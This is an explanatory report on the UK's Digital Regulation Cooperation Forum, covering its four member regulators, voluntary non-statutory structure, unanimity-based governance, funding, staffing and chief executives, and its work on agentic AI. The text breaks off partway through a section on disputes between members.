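# The UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: structure, governance, funding and leadership

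## What is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and why was it created?

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is a voluntary body in which four British regulators work together to oversee digital services. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set it up in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) became a full member the next year. The forum has no legal powers. Its staff organise joint research and publications, while each regulator still makes its own rules and enforcement decisions.

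### The four regulators and the laws they enforce

The CMA enforces competition and consumer law across the whole economy. It acts against anti-competitive conduct under the Competition Act 1998 and studies whole markets under the Enterprise Act 2002. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 strengthened its powers. The CMA can now designate a technology company as having "strategic market status" if it has substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity, and then impose remedies on it. It can also decide that a business has broken consumer law and fine it without going to court first, according to the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on AI software that acts for its users.

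The ICO enforces data protection law, including the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018, which govern what public and private organisations may do with personal information. It also enforces the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 (PECR), which cover cookies and marketing by email or text, and is the regulator for freedom of information. On 30 September 2026 it became a board-led body called the Information Commission, with the same functions (Rijo, 2026, *DRCF*, on the marketing news site PPC Land). The regulators still use the abbreviation ICO.

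Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversees television, radio, telecoms, post and the radio spectrum. The Online Safety Act 2023 extended its role to internet search services and "user-to-user" services, where people can see what other users post. Providers of these services must assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content and that children will encounter harmful content.

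The FCA regulates the conduct of financial firms. *The neo-regulation of internet platforms in the UK* (Schlesinger, 2021) puts their number at about 51,000. The FCA's powers come from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. A firm needs permission to carry on a regulated activity, such as advising on investments, and must then meet the Consumer Duty, the FCA's requirement that firms deliver good outcomes for their customers.

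### One app, four sets of rules

These laws mostly apply to what a company does, whatever technology it uses, so one product can fall under all of them. Suppose a company launches an app that groups its users by income, savings and spending and recommends investments to each group. The app also has a message board where users swap tips.

The ICO regulates the profiling. The company needs a lawful basis for using the data, has to tell people that it is profiling them, and must stop marketing to anyone who objects. If software alone makes a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the law may require meaningful human involvement. An offer of credit may be such a decision.

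Whether the FCA regulates a recommendation depends on how specific it is. Under the rough boundary described in HM Treasury's *Targeted Support Consultation Response* (2025), a company may suggest a stocks and shares ISA, a type of tax-free account, without FCA authorisation because that counts as guidance. It generally needs permission to recommend a particular investment to hold inside the account.

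The message board probably makes the app a user-to-user service, in which case Ofcom will expect the company to deal with the risk of fraudulent posts. The CMA could act if the company misled people about the app's charges or tied them into unfair terms. Competition law would apply if the company used the app to exchange commercially sensitive information with rivals.

In *The Future of Agentic AI*, the DRCF considered a similar case, a retailer's AI shopping assistant, and found that ordinary tasks could involve all four regulators. Recommending store credit might bring in the FCA. Checking other shops' websites for an out-of-stock item might make the assistant a search service under the Online Safety Act, although the DRCF cautioned that this would depend on the facts.

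Real products now raise the same questions. On 24 November 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK. The CMA (2026) said the same day that consumer law applied to Muse, that such agents also had implications for data protection and financial services, and that the four regulators had been preparing together through the forum. The next day, Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reported that technology companies could come within financial regulation if their agents arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers.

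### Where two regimes pull apart

A company can usually meet all four sets of duties, although doing so is a burden. Complying is harder when one regime encourages what another restricts. Something close to this happened with a financial scheme that resembles the imaginary app.

The FCA estimates that the markets for financial advice and guidance underserve around 23 million people. The FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) sets out its response, "targeted support", in which an authorised firm groups customers with shared characteristics and suggests a course of action designed for the group. For example, a firm might suggest that people with spare cash savings invest some of them. The scheme went live on 6 April 2026. It depends heavily on the firm approaching customers first, since a person who is saving too little for retirement may not know to ask.

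But the marketing rules restrict that first move. Under PECR, a firm may not send marketing by email, text or direct message unless the recipient has consented or the "soft opt-in" applies. The soft opt-in covers existing customers if the firm offered them a simple way to refuse when it first collected their details and in every message afterwards. It extends only to similar products that they would reasonably expect to hear about. UK GDPR adds an absolute right to object to direct marketing. By the time the FCA consulted on its scheme in June 2025, firms and trade associations had warned it that these rules could significantly hinder delivery, Brown reported in *Targeted support* for Professional Adviser. A firm could comply with both the marketing rules and the FCA's by not contacting customers, but that would have defeated the purpose of the scheme.

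The ICO and FCA replied on 11 December 2025 with their *Jointly Prepared Statement* (2025). They issued it in their own names rather than the forum's, though it deals with the kind of question the forum exists to handle. Firms may advertise targeted support on a screen that every customer sees after logging in, because the message does not single anyone out. They may send a neutral notice that the service exists, even to customers who have not agreed to marketing, as long as it does not urge them to click on a link. They may still warn customers who are drawing down their pensions too fast.

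The regulators' statement clarified how firms could comply with both regimes but did not change the law, which was a matter for ministers. HM Treasury accepted on the same day that the statement might not meet every concern, particularly those of workplace pension providers, which have fewer opportunities to obtain consent. It promised secondary legislation to let those providers send targeted support messages to members who have not opted out of marketing. Rigby (2026), a Treasury minister, repeated the commitment in March 2026 in *Financial Services*, a written answer to Parliament.

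### From bilateral work to a forum

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom were cooperating well before 2020, in pairs and through wider groups such as the UK Regulators Network. But by 2020 all three had more new work coming, much of it about the same few companies.

In March 2019 a government-commissioned panel led by the Harvard economist Jason Furman recommended a new Digital Markets Unit, with links to all three regulators, to set rules for the most powerful platforms. The panel also wanted more "data openness" while respecting privacy, so its competition proposals involved data protection, which the ICO regulates. A year later the government asked the CMA to lead a taskforce on the idea, with members from the ICO and Ofcom. Ministers had meanwhile said they were inclined to make Ofcom the regulator for online harms, and the ICO's code on protecting children's data was before Parliament. The transition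 period after the UK's departure from the European Union was also nearing its end.

The three regulators announced the forum on 1 July 2020, though its later terms of reference date its founding to June. On the day of the announcement, the CMA also published a long study of online platforms and digital advertising, in which it found that Google and Facebook together accounted for more than a third of UK internet users' time online. In the launch press release, Ofcom's *UK regulators join forces to ensure online services work well for consumers* (2020), Simon McDougall of the ICO welcomed a forum that "formalises our existing collaborative efforts".

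In the DRCF's launch document, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, the three founding regulators pointed out that their responsibilities already overlapped. The CMA and Ofcom both dealt with competition concerns, and all three protected consumers in some way. Their main objective was to develop and enforce their rules coherently. The other five were to inform policy with their joint expertise, pool skills and resources, anticipate new technology, promote innovation and work with regulators abroad. They said they would invite a senior official from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport to some meetings, and that the forum was "not a decision-making body".

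Schlesinger, a professor at the University of Glasgow, thinks that ministers approved the plan beforehand but that the initiative was the regulators' own. He also concludes that they had a less public-spirited motive, which was to forestall "a powerful new rival". The obvious alternative to a forum was a single digital regulator, on the model of Ofcom, which absorbed five older bodies in 2003. Schlesinger relies on the forum's argument in 2021, the year after its launch, that a new digital authority might duplicate existing work. He may well be right about the motive, but his conclusion is an inference, and the pandemic disrupted his plans to interview politicians and officials.

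The FCA was an observer from the start, according to *The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, an article by Ofcom's public policy director (Davies, 2021). It became a full member on 1 April 2021. By then, the CMA's taskforce had advised that the new Digital Markets Unit should work with the FCA on financial services. The forum's membership has not changed since April 2021.

### Voluntary, non-statutory and unincorporated

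Regulators joined the forum voluntarily and may leave it. Under the DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022), a departing regulator must give notice of three months or until the end of the current workplan (the yearly list of joint projects), whichever is longer. Members agree to contribute people and money, but the terms contain no penalty for failing to do so.

The forum is non-statutory because no Act of Parliament created it or gave it duties and powers. A public body needs legislation to make binding rules for companies or fine them, so the forum can do neither. Its rules generally require all four chief executives to agree on decisions, but even an agreed decision does not override or compel any of the regulators.

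The forum is "unincorporated", which means that, unlike a company, it has no legal identity separate from its members. It therefore cannot ordinarily sign contracts or employ people in its own name, so one of its members has to do so instead. For instance, some of the forum's small staff are employed through arrangements with Ofcom.

The DRCF therefore cannot license or fine the owner of the investment app. The FCA grants or refuses permission, the ICO investigates misuse of data, and each is legally responsible for its own decisions. The forum's publications do not commit its members to a policy unless the members say so, and *The Future of Agentic AI* opens with a warning to that effect. All the authority lies with the regulators, so Rijo's description of the forum as a coordination layer "above" them is a little misleading. The DRCF presents its lack of a statutory remit as an advantage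 that lets members respond quickly to new technology.

### Goals and output

The terms of reference give the forum three goals. The first is coherence, which means the forum should help resolve tensions between overlapping regimes and make the position clear to people and industry. The second is collaboration, as the members aim to work together on complex problems they share. The third is to build their capabilities by learning from one another, which matters because all four need staff who understand the same technology.

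In 2024 the forum added a three-year vision to 2027. The overall aim is to protect and empower people who use digital services while "unlocking economic growth". The supporting aims are to help the regulators work effectively, take a leading part in discussions at home and abroad, and prepare for future developments. In 2020 the founders wrote about innovation and the UK's global position, but economic growth was not among their six objectives.

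Most of the forum's work results in publications, events or advice. Members issue joint statements on how their rules apply to a subject, such as *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). In November 2026, after that statement, the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that sell personal AI agents (DRCF, 2026). The forum also produces foresight papers and calls for evidence, and its 2026/27 workplan includes research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks. It ran the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that offered companies with new products informal advice across all four regulatory regimes. The pilot's successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, took AI agents as its first subject. In 2023 the forum launched an international network that links it with similar groups of regulators overseas.

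## Who takes decisions in the forum, and what happens when they disagree?

The heads of the four regulators take the forum's main decisions, and all four have to agree. If they cannot, nobody has the power to decide for them, and each regulator acts separately under its own legislation. These rules come from the terms of reference, which the DRCF published on 5 September 2022. The copy on the government's website in January 2026 showed no later revision.

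### Who answers to whom

The chief executives of the four member regulators set the forum's direction and meet every quarter. They also have to provide staff for its work and promote it inside their own organisations. One of them chairs the forum.

The DRCF chief executive runs the forum day to day and answers to all four regulators. The job includes drawing up the programme of work, proposing the budget and leading the core team. The core team is small, so specialists from the regulators do much of the work on each project. According to the DRCF, a project may involve two, three or all four regulators.

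Two groups of senior staff connect the forum to its members. The directors advise their chief executives on the forum's strategy, help find staff for it and may stand in for them on forum business. Project sponsors take charge of individual projects. A sponsor agrees who will work on the project, checks the quality of the results and steers the work through approval at the sponsor's own regulator.

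Directors answer to the head of their own regulator. The terms do not specify whom sponsors answer to, but sponsors are also senior staff at a member regulator. The DRCF chief executive therefore has to deliver a programme largely through people someone else manages. If a director from the FCA thinks a project no longer deserves the FCA's time, the DRCF chief executive can argue the point with the FCA's chief executive but cannot overrule either.

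### The chair

The member chief executives elect a chair from among themselves for a year, by mutual consent. Rijo writes that the post rotates, which fairly describes the practice, but the rule sets no order of rotation and does not bar a chair from serving again.

The chair presides at the quarterly meetings, makes sure the regulators are equally represented, and leads the appointment and appraisal of the DRCF chief executive. The chair has no casting vote but can influence the forum's emphasis. In the foreword to the DRCF's *2025/26 Workplan* (2025), for example, Sarah Cardell of the CMA described making the UK an attractive place to innovate as "the theme of my tenure as chair".

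| DRCF chair | Regulator | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Melanie Dawes | Ofcom | 2021 to at least April 2022 |
| John Edwards | ICO | 2023 |
| Nikhil Rathi | FCA | Probably 2024/25 |
| Sarah Cardell | CMA | Spring 2025 to at least May 2026 |

It is unclear who chaired the forum in its first months, if anyone did. Dawes was already chair when the forum announced its first chief executive, according to ITPro's *Former Google director Gill Whitehead appointed CEO of UK digital regulator forum*, and she signed the first annual report as chair in April 2022. Rathi's year as chair is partly an inference, because it falls between Edwards's and Cardell's and would have been the FCA's turn.

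Cardell was the "incoming" chair in April 2025, so a one-year term would have ended in about April 2026. But the Institute for Government, a think tank, listed her as chair in May 2026, according to Rijo. Her colleagues may have re-elected her, or the handover may have been late. It is uncertain whether she still held the post in December 2026.

The ICO's representative changed after Edwards resigned as Information Commissioner on 19 June 2026. The ICO said that the law passes a commissioner's reserved responsibilities to the deputy commissioners during a vacancy, and that Paul Arnold had taken them on. Arnold was also the interim chief executive designate of the new Information Commission. A vacancy at the top of one regulator need not stop the forum from reaching unanimous decisions, because someone can still act for that regulator.

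### What all four must agree

The member chief executives should agree unanimously on the forum's workplan, strategy, policy and operations. They also need unanimity to approve the budget, admit a member, appoint the DRCF chief executive for an initial two years, amend the terms of reference or close the forum. Any one regulator can block any of these decisions.

The terms slightly restrict the veto over the budget. Members undertake not to withhold approval unreasonably, and they split the costs equally unless all four agree otherwise. But the terms do not define "unreasonably", appoint anyone to judge it, or provide a fallback budget if the financial year begins without an agreement.

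Even a unanimous decision does not bind the forum's four members, so any of them can back out later. For example, if all four agreed in January to publish guidance on AI shopping assistants by June, the CMA could still pull its staff off the work in May for an urgent investigation. The other three could complain but could not stop it. Making the forum's decisions binding would probably have required legislation.

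This freedom also makes the veto less damaging than it would be in a body with its own powers. If one regulator blocks a joint project, the others may still pursue the same idea separately or in a smaller group.

### A dispute over a joint statement

The forum's terms contain no formal disputes procedure, but the roles they set out suggest how a disagreement would be handled. For example, the four regulators could be drafting a joint statement on investment scams in apps that let users message each other. Ofcom's staff might want to encourage companies to scan private messages for signs of fraud, while the ICO's staff might object that companies would end up reading far more personal information than they need.

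The project sponsors try to resolve the disagreement first, since they are responsible for resolving policy matters within their projects. They might limit the advice to public posts, or add safeguards on how long a company may keep the messages it scans. Each sponsor would have to clear the new wording within their own regulator. They should also tell their directors and the core team about the problem.

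If the sponsors can't settle a disagreement, it goes to the directors, whose duties include "acting as a point of resolution for risks, issues and differences of opinion". But each director must also make sure that the forum's work reflects their own regulator's policy, so Ofcom's director, for example, would be negotiating for Ofcom while trying to settle the disagreement.

A disagreement reaches the member chief executives last, perhaps at their next quarterly meeting. The DRCF chief executive can suggest a compromise and the chair can press for an answer, but neither can impose a decision. If Ofcom, the CMA and the FCA favour scanning and the ICO does not, the three-to-one majority has no effect.

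The chief executives may never settle the matter, and the terms set no deadline for doing so. As Rijo puts it, the forum has "no power to break a deadlock". The regulators might publish a shorter statement that leaves out scanning, or abandon the project. Ofcom could still recommend scanning in its own guidance while the ICO warned against it. Companies would have to comply with both sets of laws, with less help reconciling them. If the ICO then took action against a company that had followed Ofcom's advice, a court might have to decide what the law required. Ministers or Parliament could also change the law, as HM Treasury promised to do for pension providers that want to send targeted support messages.

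Outsiders cannot tell how often real disputes get this far, because the minutes of the chief executives' meetings are not public. A planned publication that never appears is weak evidence of a dispute. In their plan for 2024/25, for example, the members proposed to update a joint statement on competition and data protection that the CMA and the ICO had issued in 2021, but they did not do so. The DRCF said this was because the timing of changes to data protection law had shifted. That is plausible, since a new data bill had entered Parliament in October 2024 and a statement written before it passed might soon have been out of date.

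The four members can also agree on a difficult new subject, as they did in the DRCF joint statement on personal AI agents of 30 October 2026.

### Joining and leaving

A new member must be an independent public body with statutory powers to regulate digital services, and those powers must overlap significantly with the existing members' powers. All four members must also consent to its admission, after considering whether it would bring a net benefit to the forum's goals. They are meant to revisit their membership decisions every year.

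The Gambling Commission, which licenses online betting, could probably make a case for membership, but the Advertising Standards Authority would struggle to do so because it is a self-regulatory body funded by the advertising industry. Both nevertheless contributed to a library of digital research that the forum opened in March 2022, according to the DRCF's *Annual report 2021 to 2022* (2022). Outside organisations can become partners in particular projects, and the forum has held regular roundtables for other regulators since September 2021. A regulator can therefore take part in some of the work without paying a quarter or a fifth of the forum's costs.

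A member does not need a reason or a minister's permission to leave. After giving notice, it must stay for at least three months or until the end of the workplan period, whichever is later. Workplans follow the financial year, so the current one runs to 31 March 2027.

If the FCA had given notice on 1 June 2026, the three-month minimum would have ended on 1 September, but the FCA would have remained a member until the workplan period ended on 31 March 2027. If it gives notice on 1 March 2027, the three-month minimum will keep it in the forum until 1 June, after the workplan period has ended.

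In the second case, the FCA would still be a member at the start of April, when the next year's budget is due. On a literal reading of the terms, the other three would need its approval for that year's spending, even though it would be a member for only two months of the year. A regulator that wants to avoid this should give notice by the end of December.

### The yearly cycle

The forum issues a call for input each autumn, an open invitation to suggest subjects for joint work. The member chief executives then agree a workplan for the coming financial year, which starts on 1 April. They have until the end of April to publish it, so it may appear several weeks into the year it covers. The annual report on the previous year should come out at the same time.

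The October 2024 call drew 47 responses, about half from industry and 41% from civil society and academia. Several respondents asked the forum to look at agentic AI. In the workplan that followed, the members committed to studying the subject and publishing on it in 2026, which led to *The Future of Agentic AI*. They also promised to reconsider the unused suggestions when planning the following year's work.

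The forum published its current workplan, its sixth, on 27 April 2026. As well as the research on consumers' attitudes to AI risks, the DRCF (2026) announced a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks. A new "DRCF Research Lab" will coordinate the four regulators' research agendas. According to MLex's *Fast-moving AI set as priority for UK cross-agency regulatory oversight* (2026), the plan also covers economic growth, online harms and "smart data", which lets customers authorise other companies to receive their data securely.

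The forum continues to consult after the plan is published. For the consumer project, it issued a separate *Call for Input* on consumer interest and AI, aimed particularly at consumer groups and civil society. It also offered some respondents the chance to attend discussion sessions.

The forum has mostly kept to its timetable. It published the 2025/26 annual report on the same day as the new workplan, and on 17 April 2024 it published both the DRCF (2024) workplan and the report on the previous year. In 2025, it published the DRCF (2025) workplan on 30 April, just within the deadline, but the DRCF's *Annual Reports* page dates the 2024/25 report to 7 July, almost ten weeks later. That delay breached the terms, although they set no penalty for lateness.

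### What ministers can ask for

Ministers have no vote in the forum, but its representatives regularly meet the government and parliamentarians. The directors are the obvious contacts for civil servants because they represent their regulators' policies and can act for their chief executives.

In a letter published in 2022, at about the same time as the terms of reference, the culture secretary wrote to the DRCF about its part in the government's "pro-innovation" approach to digital regulation. Financial Institutions News reported that the government invited the forum to consider joint work on AI governance, online advertising, the National Data Strategy (the government's programme for making better use of data), and consistent policy across online safety, data and competition.

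The letter was an invitation, and the four chief executives could leave any of its requests out of their workplan. Its effect is hard to judge because the forum was already doing much of what ministers wanted. Its 2021/22 priorities had included algorithms and advertising technology, and the CMA and the ICO had already issued their statement on competition and data protection.

Ministers can ask the regulators, rather than the forum, for formal advice. In April 2021, the culture secretary asked the CMA to work with Ofcom on a possible code of conduct for dealings between online platforms and publishers such as newspapers. The two regulators delivered their advice that November. It was their own rather than the forum's, although the DRCF reported that they had drawn on experts from its advertising technology group.

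The regulators also write to ministers on their own behalf. According to the DRCF, they addressed their letter of 16 November 2026 on personal AI agents to the Chancellor, the culture and business secretaries, and the Minister for AI.

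## Who pays for, staffs and leads the forum?

The four member regulators pay equal shares of the forum's budget and lend it most of its staff. Ofcom does much of the administration, and the government has funded at least two projects. The forum has had two chief executives, Gill Whitehead and Kate Jones.

### From no budget to a shared one

At first the forum had no budget of its own. In January 2022 Ofcom told a member of the public that it held no figure for one, because the forum was a voluntary body whose members resourced it individually, and it therefore had no "overarching budget" (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2022). The regulators were clearly spending money on the forum by then, since it already had a chief executive.

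The terms of reference changed this eight months later by introducing a yearly budget, normally split equally, although the forum remained voluntary. A separate financial memorandum of understanding sets out the arrangements. Under the terms, the DRCF core team must report spending against the budget every quarter and produce a yearly statement of compliance with financial controls.

### What each regulator contributed

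The contributions for 2022/23 became public through parliamentary questions. Because the forum belongs to no single department, the science department answered for the ICO and Ofcom, and the business department answered for the CMA. The Treasury passed its questions to the FCA.

| Member regulator | Cash contribution, 2022/23 | Staff provided |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | £88,954 | Five secondees |
| ICO | £81,754 | Three secondees |
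| FCA | About £82,000 | Three secondees |
| Ofcom | £82,000 | Four full-time-equivalent posts |

The cash contributions came to about £335,000. The ICO's figure excludes the pay of its secondees, according to the minister's answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament, and the others' figures almost certainly do too. The FCA (2024) told the MP Matt Hancock in a letter that it had lent three people as well as paying £82,000, which would hardly have covered three salaries for a year.

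The CMA paid exactly £7,200 more than the ICO, even though the members were supposed to split the costs equally. Kevin Hollinrake, the business minister who disclosed the CMA's contribution to the DRCF, did not explain the difference. The CMA could have paid for a single extra item, since the difference is a round number, but this is a guess.

Staff probably cost much more than the shared budget. The FCA's letter included its pay scales from April 2024, which allow a rough estimate. If all 15 people had earned the FCA's minimum for a regulatory associate outside London (£41,800), their salaries would have totalled £627,000 a year. At the maximum for a senior associate in London (£86,600), they would have totalled about £1.3 million. These totals are two to four times the cash budget, before pensions and employers' national insurance. The estimate applies one regulator's later pay rates to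 all four and assumes that everyone worked full time all year, which some secondees may not have done.

The equal split therefore covers the smaller part of the cost. The CMA lent two more people than the ICO did. Even at the lowest rate in the estimate, two people for a year would have cost more than £80,000, about as much as one member's cash contribution. In 2022/23 the members contributed equal money but not equal staff, although the DRCF's website describes it as "resourced and funded equally" by them.

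No later figures for the contributions appear to be public. The contents page of the DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) lists no finance section, and the forum's annual reports web page has no separate financial statement. The terms require the core team to produce one but not to publish it. Anyone who wants the current total would probably have to ask each regulator again.

(The 2024/25 report bears the date April 2025, and in it the DRCF describes it as appearing alongside the workplan. The July date on the website may therefore be the date of a later upload, in which case the forum met its deadline that year after all.)

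### Does the forum save its members money?

In its 2024/25 report, the DRCF estimated that joint research on AI alone had "likely saved each regulator £200k", more than twice what the ICO contributed in cash two years earlier. That year's work on AI included a survey of 4,000 consumers and another of 750 businesses that develop or use generative AI.

The DRCF did not show how it reached the estimate, which depends on what the regulators would have done separately. A regulator that would have commissioned a smaller survey, or none, saved less. Sharing a survey still makes sense when four regulators have the same question about how people use chatbots.

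If the four regulators shared the research equally, and each would otherwise have bought all of it, the estimated saving of £200,000 each implies a total cost of about £267,000. That would have used up most of a budget the size of the forum's in 2022/23, so either the budget had grown or the regulators were paying for research separately. The second explanation fits the DRCF's *Delivering impact through cooperation*, which describes consumer research on generative AI as a joint project of the FCA and the CMA.

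### The core team and Ofcom's part in it

The core team seems to have grown slowly. The regulators provided about 15 people in 2022/23, and the team had 16 members in April 2025. The Institute for Government put the team at "around 20 full-time staff" in May 2026, according to Rijo. These counts may not be strictly comparable, because the earliest includes both individual secondees and full-time posts.

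Secondees know how their home regulator works and whom to ask there, but they remain employees of regulators whose interests may differ from the forum's. An ICO secondee who thinks the ICO is being unreasonable may hesitate to press the point with managers who will later decide on their promotion. The forum also takes graduates on secondment, through a scheme that moves them between the regulators early in their careers.

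Schlesinger and Kretschmer drew on interviews and their contact with the forum's staff for *Researching the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF)*. They call the forum the "collective agent" of its members rather than a free-standing regulator, and the way it employs people supports that description.

Unlike the other regulators, Ofcom "does not technically second employees" to the forum but allocates them to support the core team, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. The distinction probably matters little to the people concerned, because they work for the forum while still employed by Ofcom, just as the other regulators' secondees are still employed by their own regulators.

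Ofcom also does much of the administration. It hosts the forum's website, according to the DRCF's *Privacy policy* (2023), and the forum's press officer has used an Ofcom email address. When the forum recruited its first chief executive, Ofcom held the emails about interviews, the job offer and her first days. In the 2024/25 report, Jones thanked Ofcom's staff for "core back office support". It is not clear whether Ofcom recovers any of the cost from the other three regulators.

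The forum cannot sign contracts, so one of its members also has to commission research and receive grants on its behalf. Ofcom is the obvious candidate because it already provides the forum's administrative support, although two regulators running a joint study could arrange the contract themselves. Ofcom does not get an extra vote for doing any of this work.

### Government grants

The government has paid for projects that the members might not have funded alone. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funded the AI and Digital Hub pilot, which opened in April 2024. The next year, the department backed a digital library of regulation.

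The library is meant to save companies from searching four regulators' websites. The owner of the investment app, for example, could look in one place for the FCA's boundary between guidance and advice, the ICO's marketing rules and Ofcom's duties for message boards. In July 2025, the DRCF (2025) said it would develop the library with the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit that tries to remove regulatory obstacles to new products. On 4 September, the DRCF (2025) announced an £800,000 grant from the office's AI Capability Fund to develop the library's prototype. The grant was more than twice the four regulators' combined cash contributions in 2022/23.

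It is unclear what the forum has built with the money. Neither the online summary of the DRCF annual report for 2025/26 nor the summary of its current workplan mentions the library of regulation. In November 2026, the menu on the DRCF website listed a research library but no library of regulation. The project may be unfinished.

Grants like these give ministers some influence over a body in which they have no vote, but the four chief executives can turn the money down. A library that explains existing rules also does not determine whom the FCA authorises or the ICO investigates. The forum had begun planning both projects before the money arrived. The Hub grew out of the forum's earlier work on helping companies launch new products, and the library already existed as a prototype.

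But the government chooses what to pay for. Both projects mainly help businesses, which fits the government's aim of having regulators support growth. If ministers regularly fund that kind of work and the members' own budget stays small, the forum could end up doing more for companies than for consumers without its members having decided to. Two grants are too few to show that this is happening, and the forum's current research on consumers' attitudes to AI risks is evidence against it.

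A development grant can also leave the members with later costs. Someone will have to update the library whenever one of the four regulators changes its guidance, because a company that relies on an old page could break the law. The DRCF did not say in its announcement who would pay for these updates.

### Gill Whitehead, 2021 to 2023

Whitehead, the first DRCF chief executive, started on 15 November 2021. She began her career as an economist at the Bank of England, then worked at Deloitte and later the BBC. She spent eight years on Channel 4's executive team, where she created its data strategy. She joined Google in 2016 and led teams there in data science, analytics and user experience, according to Ofcom's *Gill Whitehead appointed Chief Executive of Digital Regulators Forum* (2021). When she was appointed to the DRCF, she had recently completed a master's degree at the Oxford Internet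 Institute.

She therefore knew from experience how a large platform used data. Her background was also slightly awkward, because the CMA had published its study of Google's and Facebook's market power only 16 months earlier. The risk of a conflict of interest was limited because the job gave her no power to open or close an investigation.

Under Whitehead, the forum established many of its working arrangements. In April 2022 it published its first annual report and its second workplan, *Plan of work for 2022 to 2023* (2022). The terms of reference and the shared budget followed that September. Whitehead had to put those rules into practice, but she cannot take sole credit for them because the four chief executives had to approve them.

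The forum also tried to connect specialists doing similar work in different organisations. *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum 2022-2023 workplan focuses on coherence*, an article by the technology trade association techUK, describes plans for "knowledge networks" that would formally link the regulators' staff on common topics. The members also intended to fill gaps between their separate efforts to anticipate new technology, and to recruit and keep more specialists.

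During Whitehead's time at the forum, its joint projects covered children's safety and privacy, competition and privacy in online advertising, and ways to make algorithms more transparent. Some of these projects had begun before she arrived. In October 2022 the forum published research on families' attitudes to age checks, and in November it published an article on distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies.

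Whitehead left the forum, where she could only ask regulators to cooperate, after less than 17 months. By 4 April 2023 she had become Ofcom's Group Director for Online Safety, according to the DRCF (2023) announcement of her successor. There she helped the regulator prepare to use new powers under the Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed that October.

### Kate Jones, since 2023

The DRCF announced Jones's appointment on 4 April 2023, and she started on 2 May. The DRCF's *Kate Jones appointed new head of Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* (2023) describes her as a technology governance expert who had published on AI, disinformation and technical standards. Her background was in international and human rights law.

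Kate Jones had spent many years as a legal adviser and diplomat at the Foreign Office. According to the International Institute of Communications' short profile, *Kate Jones*, she was legal adviser to the UK mission to the United Nations in Geneva and the UK's deputy permanent representative to the Council of Europe in Strasbourg. She later directed Oxford University's Diplomatic Studies Programme. Diplomacy was good preparation for the forum because both involve getting agreement from people who take their instructions from someone else.

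When she was appointed, Jones promised mainly to continue the forum's existing work. Her priorities became clearer in her foreword to the 2024/25 report, where she called the AI and Digital Hub the forum's "flagship project" and stressed responsible AI, the study of emerging technology and international cooperation. She also took the forum to a wider audience. It took part in almost 70 events to promote the Hub and held talks with regulators from countries including France, Brazil and Singapore. It continued to meet quarterly with 13 UK regulators outside its membership.

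Jones used the example of privacy and competition to explain the forum's purpose in a speech to a Westminster eForum conference. She recalled a "perceived tension" in 2019 and 2020 between protecting people's data and giving competitors more access to it. The CMA and the ICO worked through the problem together and, by her account, resolved it with their joint statement of 2021. They argued in the statement that the two aims were complementary, and applied this argument to two live cases in online advertising, including Google's Privacy Sandbox.

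The example shows the forum at its best, though "dissipating" is a little strong. A joint statement can reconcile two regulators' interpretations of their laws but, as with targeted support, it cannot change the laws.

Jones's initial two-year term would have ended in early May 2025. She was still speaking as chief executive that July, when the forum announced its plan for the library, and Rijo referred to her as chief executive on 5 November 2026. The member chief executives must have extended her appointment, although the DRCF does not seem to have announced it. The terms set no limit on how long a chief executive may serve.

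By then Jones had held the job more than twice as long as Whitehead and had worked with at least three chairs: John Edwards, Nikhil Rathi and Sarah Cardell. (Rathi signed the 2024/25 report as outgoing chair, which confirms that the FCA held the chair that year.) When the chair changes roughly every year, the chief executive is most likely to remember why the members agreed to a project and what they promised to contribute.

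### What the chief executive can achieve by persuasion

Much of the chief executive's influence comes from drafting the programme and budget. The four regulators make the decisions, but they usually start from her proposals. She can also see what each of them is planning, which their own staff may not be able to do.

Suppose she wants a joint guide to AI agents that arrange loans, and needs two credit specialists from the FCA. The FCA's director replies that both are busy. She might point out that the ICO is about to publish advice on automated lending decisions, and that lenders will ask the FCA what it means for them. She could offer to have the core team write the first draft, so the specialists would only need a few days to check it. If that failed, she could ask the chair to raise the matter with the FCA's chief executive, or start the guide with the ICO and the CMA and let the FCA join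 later.

These methods work best when a regulator is short of time or has not noticed that another is working on the same problem. An estimated saving of £200,000 can also help persuade a chief executive who wonders whether the forum is worth several members of staff. Persuasion is much less effective with a regulator that understands the proposal and thinks it would harm its own work.

It is hard to tell how much Jones has achieved in this way. For instance, the core team kept AI agents on the agenda until the four regulators issued their joint statement, but by then technology companies were preparing to sell agents to the public, and each regulator had its own reasons to act. The DRCF acknowledges in the 2024/25 report that its members also cooperate outside its formal work.

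## What can the forum not do, and should it have legal powers?

The forum cannot settle a dispute between its members, give them new rights to share information or make them provide the staff they have promised. It also does not answer directly to Parliament. In 2021 a House of Lords committee proposed turning it into a statutory board with power to resolve conflicts between regulators. The government refused, and Parliament has instead passed narrower laws that require some of the regulators to consult one another.

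### Conflicts between members

The members decide unanimously, so any one of them can prolong a dispute. Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in 2021 that such conflicts would become more common. A digital product can raise finance, competition and consumer protection questions at once, and the regulators responsible may have conflicting objectives. In *Digital regulation* (2021), the committee praised the forum's "promising early work" on conflicts but found that it lacked a rigorous and accountable process for resolving them.

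The government replied that ministers and Parliament, not regulators, should resolve some conflicts. For example, if Parliament tells Ofcom to reduce online fraud and the ICO to protect people's messages, someone has to decide how much privacy to give up for safety.

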